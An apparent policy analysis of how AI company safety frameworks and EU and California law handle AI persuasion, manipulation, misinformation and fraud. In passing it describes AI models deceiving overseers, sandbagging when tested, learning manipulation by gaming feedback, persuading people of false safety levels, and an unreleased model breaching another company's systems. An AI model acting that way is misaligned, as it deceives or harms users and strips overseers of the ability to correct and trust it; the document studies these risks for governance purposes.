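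OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet the criteria but did not say which ones it fails. Persuasion is arguably both plausible and net new as a risk. For example, a party might use a model to win a close election and then start a war. The net new criterion also counts a lower cost as new, and AI has made propaganda cheaper to write.

Measurement is harder because researchers can measure how far a conversation moves someone on a 100-point scale, but that number doesn't closely track how many people might die as a result. The severity criterion depends on the same long chain of events between a conversation and any deaths. Persuasion seems to fail the last criterion most clearly, because the effects of misleading an electorate usually emerge over years, and voters can often change the government again.

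The second version also created research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. Persuasion is not one of them either, though two of them include parts of it. "Long-range autonomy" includes successful social engineering by a model during, for example, a cyberattack. "Undermining safeguards" includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model. OpenAI therefore still planned to study whether a model could deceive people in these situations, but the framework no longer required it to test whether a model could persuade large numbers of voters.

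OpenAI moved the rest of persuasion to other policies. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the Model Spec (the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as C2PA, a group that develops standards for showing where a piece of media came from, and state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

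Such labels may help people spot a fake recording of a consul or a chief executive. They help much less against a persuasive chatbot, because its users generally know it is AI, and Tomaino's experiments suggest that knowing this may not protect them.

### The dispute over the removal

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, makes the most detailed case against dropping persuasion. Mowshowitz had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the 2023 version. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they begin, but the main argument is that a very persuasive system might persuade people not to deal with the harms it causes.

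A chatbot might convince someone that doctors are lying about a treatment, which would give that person a reason to dismiss a doctor who tries to correct the mistake. A model at the old critical level could presumably convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it had not reached that level. Mowshowitz thinks the problem begins well below the critical level.

Opinions changed in a single conversation don't seem to last very long, since most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded within ten months. But the experiments used short conversations about ordinary policy questions, so they can't show what months of daily conversation would do. Mowshowitz's main concern is future models that are much more persuasive.

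Mowshowitz also objects to relying on society to respond to the risk. Society may be able to respond to moderately persuasive models, but a model at the critical level could, by definition, persuade almost anyone, including most of the officials and journalists who would have to organise a response. By the time such a model existed, it would be too late to start tracking the risk.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a related concern that companies may play down particular risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The medium ratings gave some grounds for this concern.

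Some people who defend the removal have no particular loyalty to OpenAI. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is highly critical of the company, calling it "very untrustworthy on AI safety", but Stein-Perlman thinks dropping persuasion was right. Stein-Perlman is somewhat concerned about models that can manipulate or deceive, and less concerned about models changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus. The post offers no further argument, but the distinction fits what OpenAI kept, since the research categories still include deceiving overseers.

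An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously gave two more reasons. Persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and it is a vaguer and less clearly harmful risk than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. For instance, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. That result would count as evidence of danger in a test that measured only persuasive ability.

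Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people who know little about AI. This is an objection to using such a severity test at all. A chatbot that persuades one teenager to stop eating could devastate that family, but the harm would fall far below a threshold of thousands of deaths.

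The critics have a good case that OpenAI should have kept persuasion as a research category, but a weaker case that it should have been a tracked category. The experiments and the response rates from real campaigns give little reason to expect that today's models could cause harm on the scale OpenAI set. But OpenAI created the research categories partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and persuasion fits that description well. A year later, OpenAI described harmful manipulation in much the same way.

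### The return of harmful manipulation

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework lists four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's main document on severe risks and still omits persuasion.

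OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. This is narrower than the 2023 category, because persuasion without manipulation no longer seems to count and the examples are all campaigns. The word "strategic" also seems to exclude misinformation, since a chatbot that gives the wrong tax deadline isn't doing so strategically.

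OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It gives harmful manipulation a heading and a short paragraph but no tiers. OpenAI explains that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory because the field is so new, but that can't be the whole reason, because it published tiers for loss of control and calls most of those exploratory too.

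The rest of OpenAI's process depends on the tiers that manipulation lacks. Before release, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier, and it reviews the tiers again when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but has only begun to work out how to assess manipulation. The framework therefore includes manipulation but sets no level of it that would delay a release.

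A fixed risk threshold can lead a company to slow its training of new models, as OpenAI's response to cyberattack risk shows. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its model Astra might reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it was also dealing with an incident in which another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which included a two-week pause in some of its training and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run of one kind. Its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies how manipulative a model would have to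 be to prompt a similar response.

OpenAI argues that it can do without such a test because monitoring after release deals better with many of these risks. The argument is fairly good for influence operations, where the model's persuasiveness is often not what matters most. A test before release would probably not have predicted that the Iranian operators' articles would spread much further than their comments, but OpenAI eventually found the operation by looking at how people used its products.

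But the argument is weaker for manipulation in private conversation. A user who already trusts a chatbot is paying attention to it, so the model's own behaviour matters more, and researchers can test that behaviour on volunteers before release. Monitoring also works only if someone notices a problem, and people whom a chatbot has slowly won over may not notice. Monitoring can be slow even for campaigns. OpenAI exposed the Iranian operation about 15 months after the first of its articles appeared in July 2025.

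The Preparedness Framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in progress. The announcement that month covered security, monitoring and alignment. It mentioned deception as something a misaligned model might do, but it did not mention persuasion of the public.

### Google's exploratory threshold

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. According to Mowshowitz, comparable frameworks at other AI companies didn't include it at the time either. Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. It sets a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a level of capability at which a model could pose severe risk without safeguards.

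A model reaches Google's level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes situations, over the course of their interactions with it. This must also cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini, run by Akbulut and colleagues, test the first part of this definition. The same model was much more effective in finance than in health, which may be why Google refers to specified situations. But the experiments can't establish the second part, because a participant who invests a small bonus badly isn't severely harmed. Someone has to judge what the same ability would do outside the experiment, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Google gives no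 figure for "severe". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

If a model reaches the level, Google can release it only after reviewers accept a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google also recommends a security level for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief could remove the safeguards. For manipulation it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

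Google recommends the same security for models that could manipulate people as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and more for those that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. It says it doesn't recommend more for manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework altogether for similar reasons. Google used these reasons only to decide how much security to recommend, which seems more natural, because a slow harm can still be severe.

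Google's framework has two gaps that matter for the wider category. It treats manipulation as misuse, by which Google means a threat actor using the model to cause harm. This doesn't cover a chatbot that learned manipulative habits in training and acts on them without anyone directing it. The section on misalignment covers models that evade human control, but a chatbot can flatter its users into bad decisions without evading human control.

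The other gap concerns harms that are significant but not severe. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels for these harms, and Google has set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation. They might be most useful for manipulation, because on the existing evidence, a model that leads many people into somewhat worse decisions seems more plausible than one that causes a catastrophe through conversation.

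Google also considers what other public models can do, so it may judge that its own model adds little risk if a rival has released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. That is sensible for one company's decision, but if every company counted only the risk its own model added, each might find little to worry about even if the total effect was large.

The Chinese framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory covers false content more clearly. It counts fake news as a form of persuasion, which includes at least deliberate falsehoods. Whether it also includes a chatbot's mistakes depends on how broadly one reads "fake news".

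### Why many small harms never qualify

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes cases where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures are much lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but very few frauds approach them. The Arup fraud, for example, cost about $25 million:

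$25 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent of the threshold

Forty frauds of that size would cost $1 billion in total, but if 40 different gangs committed them, they would be 40 separate incidents, each at 2.5 per cent of the threshold. The next table makes the same comparison for other losses, using $100 billion for the Preparedness Framework's "hundreds of billions". This low figure makes the smaller losses a larger share of the threshold.

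| Loss | Amount | Share of $1 billion | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI-related complaint to the FBI, 2025 | $40,000 | 0.004% | 0.00004% |
| The Arup fraud | $25 million | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| All 22,364 AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $893 million | 89% | 0.9% |
| The Binance theft | $6.3 billion | 630% | 6.3% |

All the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in a year would therefore fall short of the lower threshold, even if they all came from one incident. Binance's loss is well above that threshold, but the framework also requires that a model contribute materially to the harm. The theft may not qualify if Ori Segal is right that it needed no model. If it does qualify, it would probably count as a cyberattack, since the hackers took the money by breaking into computers.

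Misinformation has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose a popular chatbot gives 10 million people the wrong tax deadline and each of them pays a $100 fine, for a total of $1 billion. This could count as a single incident, because one fault in one model caused every fine, or as 10 million incidents of $100 each. The framework doesn't define "single incident", so it isn't clear which is right. It is harder to argue for a single incident if the chatbot gets a different fact wrong for each person, which is how hallucinations usually work.

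OpenAI introduces the thresholds with the word "including", so other severe harms can also qualify. Election interference presumably qualifies this way, since it may cause no deaths and no measurable financial loss. But a risk still has to be severe, which rules out harms like a wrong answer about a tax deadline.

There are good reasons to set a high threshold for the risks the Preparedness Framework covers. If a model reaches a critical level under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it until it has specified adequate safeguards. That would be an excessive response to a model that gets tax deadlines wrong. OpenAI also says that its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold, and that the threshold is meant to ensure the worst risks get enough attention.

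A test that looks for a single terrible event will tend to miss harm that accumulates, however large the total becomes. In 2023, OpenAI compared the effect of a medium-rated model to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. Such a workforce is dangerous because of the number of scams and biased articles it can produce, even if no single one is catastrophic.

### What usage policies catch

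Usage policies, the rules that customers accept when they use a model, cover most of the smaller harms. They generally forbid fraud and impersonation regardless of the amount involved, so using a chatbot to steal $500 breaks them just as stealing $25 million would. The company can close the account without showing that anyone lost money.

The table compares these rules with the frameworks. Most of the placements are inferences from the wording of the documents.

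| Case | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google's framework | Usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A covert disinformation campaign | Not covered | Covered, without tiers | Covered if the harm could be severe | Covered |
| Phishing or impersonation for money | Only as part of a severe cyberattack | Only as part of a severe cyberattack | Only as part of a severe cyberattack | Covered |
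| A party's chatbot that wins votes with true facts | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered by OpenAI's limits on campaigning |
| A chatbot that manipulates users without instructions | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered as misuse | Not covered, as no user broke a rule |
| A chatbot that invents a drug interaction | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, as no user broke a rule |

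OpenAI's restriction on political campaigning covers cases that the other tests miss, such as a party's chatbot that tries to win votes with carefully chosen facts. The chatbot may say nothing false, and it may be hard to show that it manipulated anyone. The restriction still applies because it depends on the purpose of the conversation, but it also restricts honest persuasion, such as helping a local candidate explain a plan for a new bus route.

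Usage policies cover a much wider range of fraud than the safety frameworks do, but they often fail to stop it. A company can enforce them only when it detects a violation, and phishing emails and romance scams are especially hard to detect because each message can look innocent. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home also has no account that the company can suspend.

Usage policies don't cover misinformation for a different reason. They tell users what not to do, and a person who asks a model whether two medicines are safe together has done nothing wrong, even if the model invents a warning and the person passes it on to friends. A rule against the error has to apply to the model or its developer. OpenAI could put such a rule in its Model Spec, for instance by requiring models to say when they don't know. But if Kalai and colleagues are right, the rule will have limited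 effect while training and testing continue to reward guesses.

Under OpenAI's plan for responding to AI safety incidents, users can also report dangerous answers through support tickets and online forms, and staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an incident. This might work for a chatbot that keeps recommending a fatal dose, since one report could lead to a correction for everyone. But a user has to recognise the mistake first, and people who ask about a dose probably don't know the right one.

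## Which of these risks the law covers

Only one of the two sets of rules behind OpenAI's second framework, the EU's, mentions manipulation. California's law defines catastrophic risk by a short list of events that does not include mass persuasion.

None of the laws discussed here bans misinformation as such. In the EU, a chatbot's unintended false claim matters legally when it contributes to a larger risk, seriously hurts someone, or spreads on a large platform. Unlike the taxonomies, EU law mostly does not test for intent, so it treats some errors more like deception than a taxonomy would.

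| Rule | Whom it covers | Applies from | Must someone intend to deceive? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, on harmful manipulation | Companies with the most advanced models, if they sign | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | No, but the distortion must be "strategic" | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Anyone who supplies AI systems or uses them professionally | February 2025 | No | Significant harm, even to one person |
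| AI Act, labelling | Suppliers and professional users | August 2026 | No | None |
| Digital Services Act and its disinformation code | Very large platforms and search engines | July 2025 for the code | No | Systemic risk, for example to elections |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | Depends on the event | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |

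### Harmful manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that gives the details, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them.

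The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four systemic risks that every company with such a model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling the strategic distortion of what people do or believe by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The methods can include persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but it requires neither.

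This definition doesn't require a false statement, so a party's chatbot that shifts millions of votes with carefully chosen facts (case E on a large scale) could qualify. The party would probably reply that true facts inform voters without distorting anything, and the Code doesn't define distortion.

The definition excludes most private harm, such as a chatbot manipulating one lonely user, but it may cover a chatbot manipulating a finance minister. It is less clear whether it covers a popular chatbot that has learned manipulative behaviour and repeats it with millions of users separately, because this affects a large population that nobody has targeted.

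For harmful manipulation, a company that follows the Code has to:

1. write scenarios of how its model could lead to the harm;
2. gather outside evidence and test the model with state-of-the-art methods;
3. estimate how likely and how severe the harm is;
4. set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached;
5. use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold the model back if it isn't;
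6. watch how people use the model after release.

The company also has to report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market.

The fourth step is stricter for the named risks than for others. A company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit some other systemic risk, but Samwald and colleagues don't allow this for manipulation. OpenAI's published compliance framework has no tiers for manipulation, so it seems to fall short of the Code, although companies may publish a summary and give the AI Office the full version. Google has set one level, but it is hard to call that level measurable because Google gives no figure for "severe".

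### Misinformation as a source of risk

Misinformation appears in two less prominent places in the Code. One is a list of examples that companies must draw on when they consider what else could go wrong, which includes "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The other is a list of model tendencies that may be sources of systemic risk, which includes hallucinating, producing misinformation and obscuring where information came from.

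| Item | Its place in the Code | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Named systemic risk | Assess it fully and set tiers |
| False content | Example of a possible risk | Consider it, and assess it fully only if it proves systemic |
| Tendency to hallucinate or produce misinformation | Possible source of risk | Take it into account when identifying systemic risks |
| Deception | Possible cause of loss of control and a means of manipulation | Consider it under both named risks |

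Companies will often exclude false content when they decide which risks are systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. Much weaker models also hallucinated, so a company could argue that wrong tax deadlines have little to do with advanced capabilities. A critic could answer that people rely more on a capable model, so its remaining errors do more damage, and that a model's reach also counts under the Code. But the company makes the first decision, and it has an obvious reason to keep its list of systemic risks short.

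Manipulation doesn't have to pass this test, because the Code already names it. That is a large practical advantage, since if companies had to decide for themselves whether persuasion was specific to advanced models and had a significant effect on the EU market, some would probably conclude that it didn't qualify.

In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, greater persuasion came with more false claims. A company that stops treating false content as a separate risk should therefore still consider hallucination when it assesses manipulation.

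Samwald and colleagues bring deception closer to misinformation by defining it as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The model doesn't have to intend anything or know that what it says is untrue, but the effect has to be systematic. The chatbot that praises a useless supplement to hopeful customers and tells sceptics the truth fits this definition well. A chatbot that invents a different wrong date each time somebody asks for a birthday probably doesn't.

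A model that gives every user the same wrong tax deadline meets the literal definition of deception, since it reliably leaves people with a false belief. But the definition probably wasn't meant to cover this case, because its examples concern evading oversight, as when a model notices that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. That is why deception also appears under loss of control, where the people with the false belief are the model's own developers. Under the Code, doubtful cases should depend on how likely and how severe the harm is, which would normally exclude the tax deadline.

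The *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomes the mention of harmful manipulation but calls the treatment of democracy too vague. It objects that risks to democracy appear only under harmful manipulation, although the list of examples also mentions democratic processes. But the examples only have to be considered, so an election risk that doesn't involve manipulation, such as a chatbot mistakenly giving voters the wrong polling date, could be considered and then dropped.

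Under the Code, a company that learns its model was directly or indirectly involved in someone's death has 10 days to send the AI Office a first report. For serious harm to health, it has 15 days. A patient's death after a chatbot invents a drug interaction (case A) would seem to qualify, even if the company had never treated false medical answers as a systemic risk. But someone first has to connect the death with the chatbot, and a doctor who sees only that the patient stopped taking a medicine may not ask why.

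### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation outright, and unlike the Code it isn't limited to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
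2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

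A chatbot that manipulates a single teenager into dangerous dieting could break the Article 5 ban, because one victim is enough. But the ban applies only if the manipulation leads to a decision, while the Code also covers effects on beliefs. Article 5 does not cover a chatbot that convinces someone of a conspiracy theory if that person does nothing about it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if it is designed to undermine free choice or objectively aims to do so, even if no human intends this. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for the point that a system can learn manipulation from its training data, and add that it can also learn to game human feedback. Incidental manipulation doesn't count as purposeful, provided the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The legal question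 is then what the company did to prevent the harm, which is much easier to investigate than what a model intended.

The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so a companion chatbot that openly pleads with a user not to leave could break it if the other conditions hold. On this point the law is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

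The ban on deceptive techniques is where it is hardest to decide whether the law covers misinformation. The Commission describes these techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim *or the effect* of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The invented drug interaction seems to have that effect, since a user believes it, stops taking a medicine they need and falls seriously ill.

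The word "technique" probably keeps ordinary hallucination outside the ban. It suggests a method that a system keeps using because it works, and the Commission's own example is a system that learns to deceive because deception improves its performance. A wrong guess about two medicines isn't a method of achieving anything. The Commission also says that the prohibitions should be read narrowly, since they carry the largest fines. A chatbot that has learned which falsehoods please people is much more likely to break the law. This distinction is close to the one Fallis draws using the idea of function, though it is based on statutory wording rather than a theory of disinformation.

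Impersonation is an easier case. The law firm Freshfields highlights one of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique, a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as the victim's friend or relative. A fraud like the one at Arup could meet all four conditions. An administrative fine adds little to the criminal penalties a gang already faces, so the ban matters more for companies that supply the tools. They must take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse, such as building in safeguards and excluding banned uses in their terms.

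### Labels for deepfakes and chatbots

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required disclosure. Chatbots must tell people that they are AI unless this is obvious, and AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can read. Organisations that use AI professionally must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

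According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), these rules are meant to reduce "impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale, and fraud", which covers nearly the whole category. Labelling can help with all of these because the requirement doesn't depend on whether the content is false or what anyone intended. For example, a video of a synthetic chief executive congratulating the staff on a good year needs a label even if the content is accurate.

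A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles something existing and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission applies this test whether or not anyone intended to mislead. It also reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. Photographs of an invented manager or of a romance scammer's character would therefore count, as would a clone of a real politician's voice.

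These rules have three large gaps for the risks discussed here:

- People who lie for a living are unlikely to label their lies. An unlabelled deepfake does at least give the authorities something to prove that doesn't depend on the content being false.
- Private individuals and platforms that only pass content on have no duty to label it. The user who repeats a chatbot's claim to friends (case B) is therefore free to do so.
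- Editorial review removes the duty for text. The articles that Iran's invented journalists sold to real publications might have qualified for this exemption, because real editors handled them.

Readers can also learn from a label how content was made, but not whether it is accurate. For example, a correctly labelled chatbot can still give the wrong dose for a medicine.

Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling by the end of July.

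### What platforms must do about false content

EU law covers the user in case B only indirectly, through the platform where the claim spreads. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. These risks include harm to elections, public debate and public health. A false claim about medicines can contribute to such a risk whether a propagandist or a worried parent posted it.

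The Act's Code of Conduct on Disinformation is more explicit. It began as a self-regulatory agreement and became part of the Act's system in July 2025. Despite its name, it also covers misinformation, such as a false claim that someone shares in good faith with family and friends. Most AI taxonomies leave this situation out.

The commitments mostly concern behaviour, as OpenAI's investigations do. They cover fake accounts, impersonation, malicious deepfakes and the leaking of hacked material, which would include the genuine emails leaked from Macron's campaign. They also include giving users more context and working with fact-checkers. They don't require platforms to delete lawful statements just because they are false.

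Signing the disinformation code is voluntary too, and signatories choose which commitments to accept. X left an earlier version in 2023. The Act's own duties bind every very large platform, and regulators can use the code as a benchmark for whether a platform has done enough. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Act over Grok, its AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation followed the appearance of manipulated sexual images on the platform, a harm that some lists group with impersonation but that has little to do with persuasion.

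The Act regulates services that carry other people's content, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot's private answers. It applies to them most easily when the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is much narrower. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and it requires the larger ones to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

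A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes theft by false pretences.
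3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Mass persuasion doesn't meet this definition by itself. A model that swung a national election would have committed none of the listed crimes. Even if the new government's policies led to deaths, the law would still require one of the three kinds of event. Persuasion can matter as a means to such an event, for instance if a model talks an engineer into giving it access it shouldn't have and then causes enough damage to meet the definition.

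Fraud is the part of the category that fits best, because theft by false pretences means getting someone's property by lying to them. Suppose a model ran investment scams on its own and took $60,000 each from 20,000 people:

20,000 × $60,000 = $1.2 billion

That would pass the financial threshold if all the thefts counted as one incident, which is easier to argue when one model ran them than when 40 gangs did. But if a gang directed the model, the theft clause wouldn't apply, because humans would be overseeing it. For the same reason, the clause wouldn't cover the Binance theft, even if the hackers had used AI throughout. It covers only thefts that a model commits without human oversight, presumably because ordinary criminal law already deals with people who use AI to steal.

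Misinformation fits the definition less well. If a chatbot's wrong tax deadline cost its users $1.2 billion in fines, the harm would be just as large, but a human who made that mistake wouldn't be guilty of theft, because theft by false pretences requires an intent to defraud. California's law therefore makes intent matter again for this kind of harm, but it doesn't explain how to apply the intent test to a model.

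The law treats deception of the developer separately. Companies have to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Like the EU's Code, the law treats a model's deception of its supervisors as a problem of control. A company would not have to report a model for deceiving its users unless the consequences were catastrophic.

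### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require safeguards. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office can also have a model withdrawn from the market, although the European Commission says the office prefers to start with technical discussions.

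The AI Office also enforces the ban on manipulation when one company supplies both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other products, usually including a companion app that a small firm builds on somebody else's model. The European Commission acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, these cover how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU, what the companies have changed, and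 reports that new models are harder to monitor. These questions about security and control make sense after a model broke into another company's systems, but the answers won't show whether anyone has assessed manipulation properly.

Work on manipulation is at an earlier stage. The Code lets each company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so two companies could assess quite different dangers under the same heading. Shared scenarios would make their assessments easier to compare. The AI Office's 2025 call for outside technical help on AI safety included work to model how harmful manipulation could happen and to develop tests for it.

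In July 2026, the AI Office also discussed with the Code's signatories how studying a model's use after release can help assess systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This should be especially useful for manipulation, where experiments can measure a change of mind but not its consequences. At the same meeting, the office said that companies should not use a competitor's unsafe model as a reason to proceed with their own, except in exceptional circumstances. That would limit the problem of each company counting only the risk its own model adds.

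Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to fully enforce the rules. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check test results. The letter mainly concerns cyberattacks and loss of control, but the argument also applies to manipulation.

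At their meeting on 16 November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum considered AI companions as a possible topic for future advice. A companion can influence one person for months without affecting a large population, so the Code's definition of manipulation may not cover it. Article 5 could apply, but only if the influence has led to significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.
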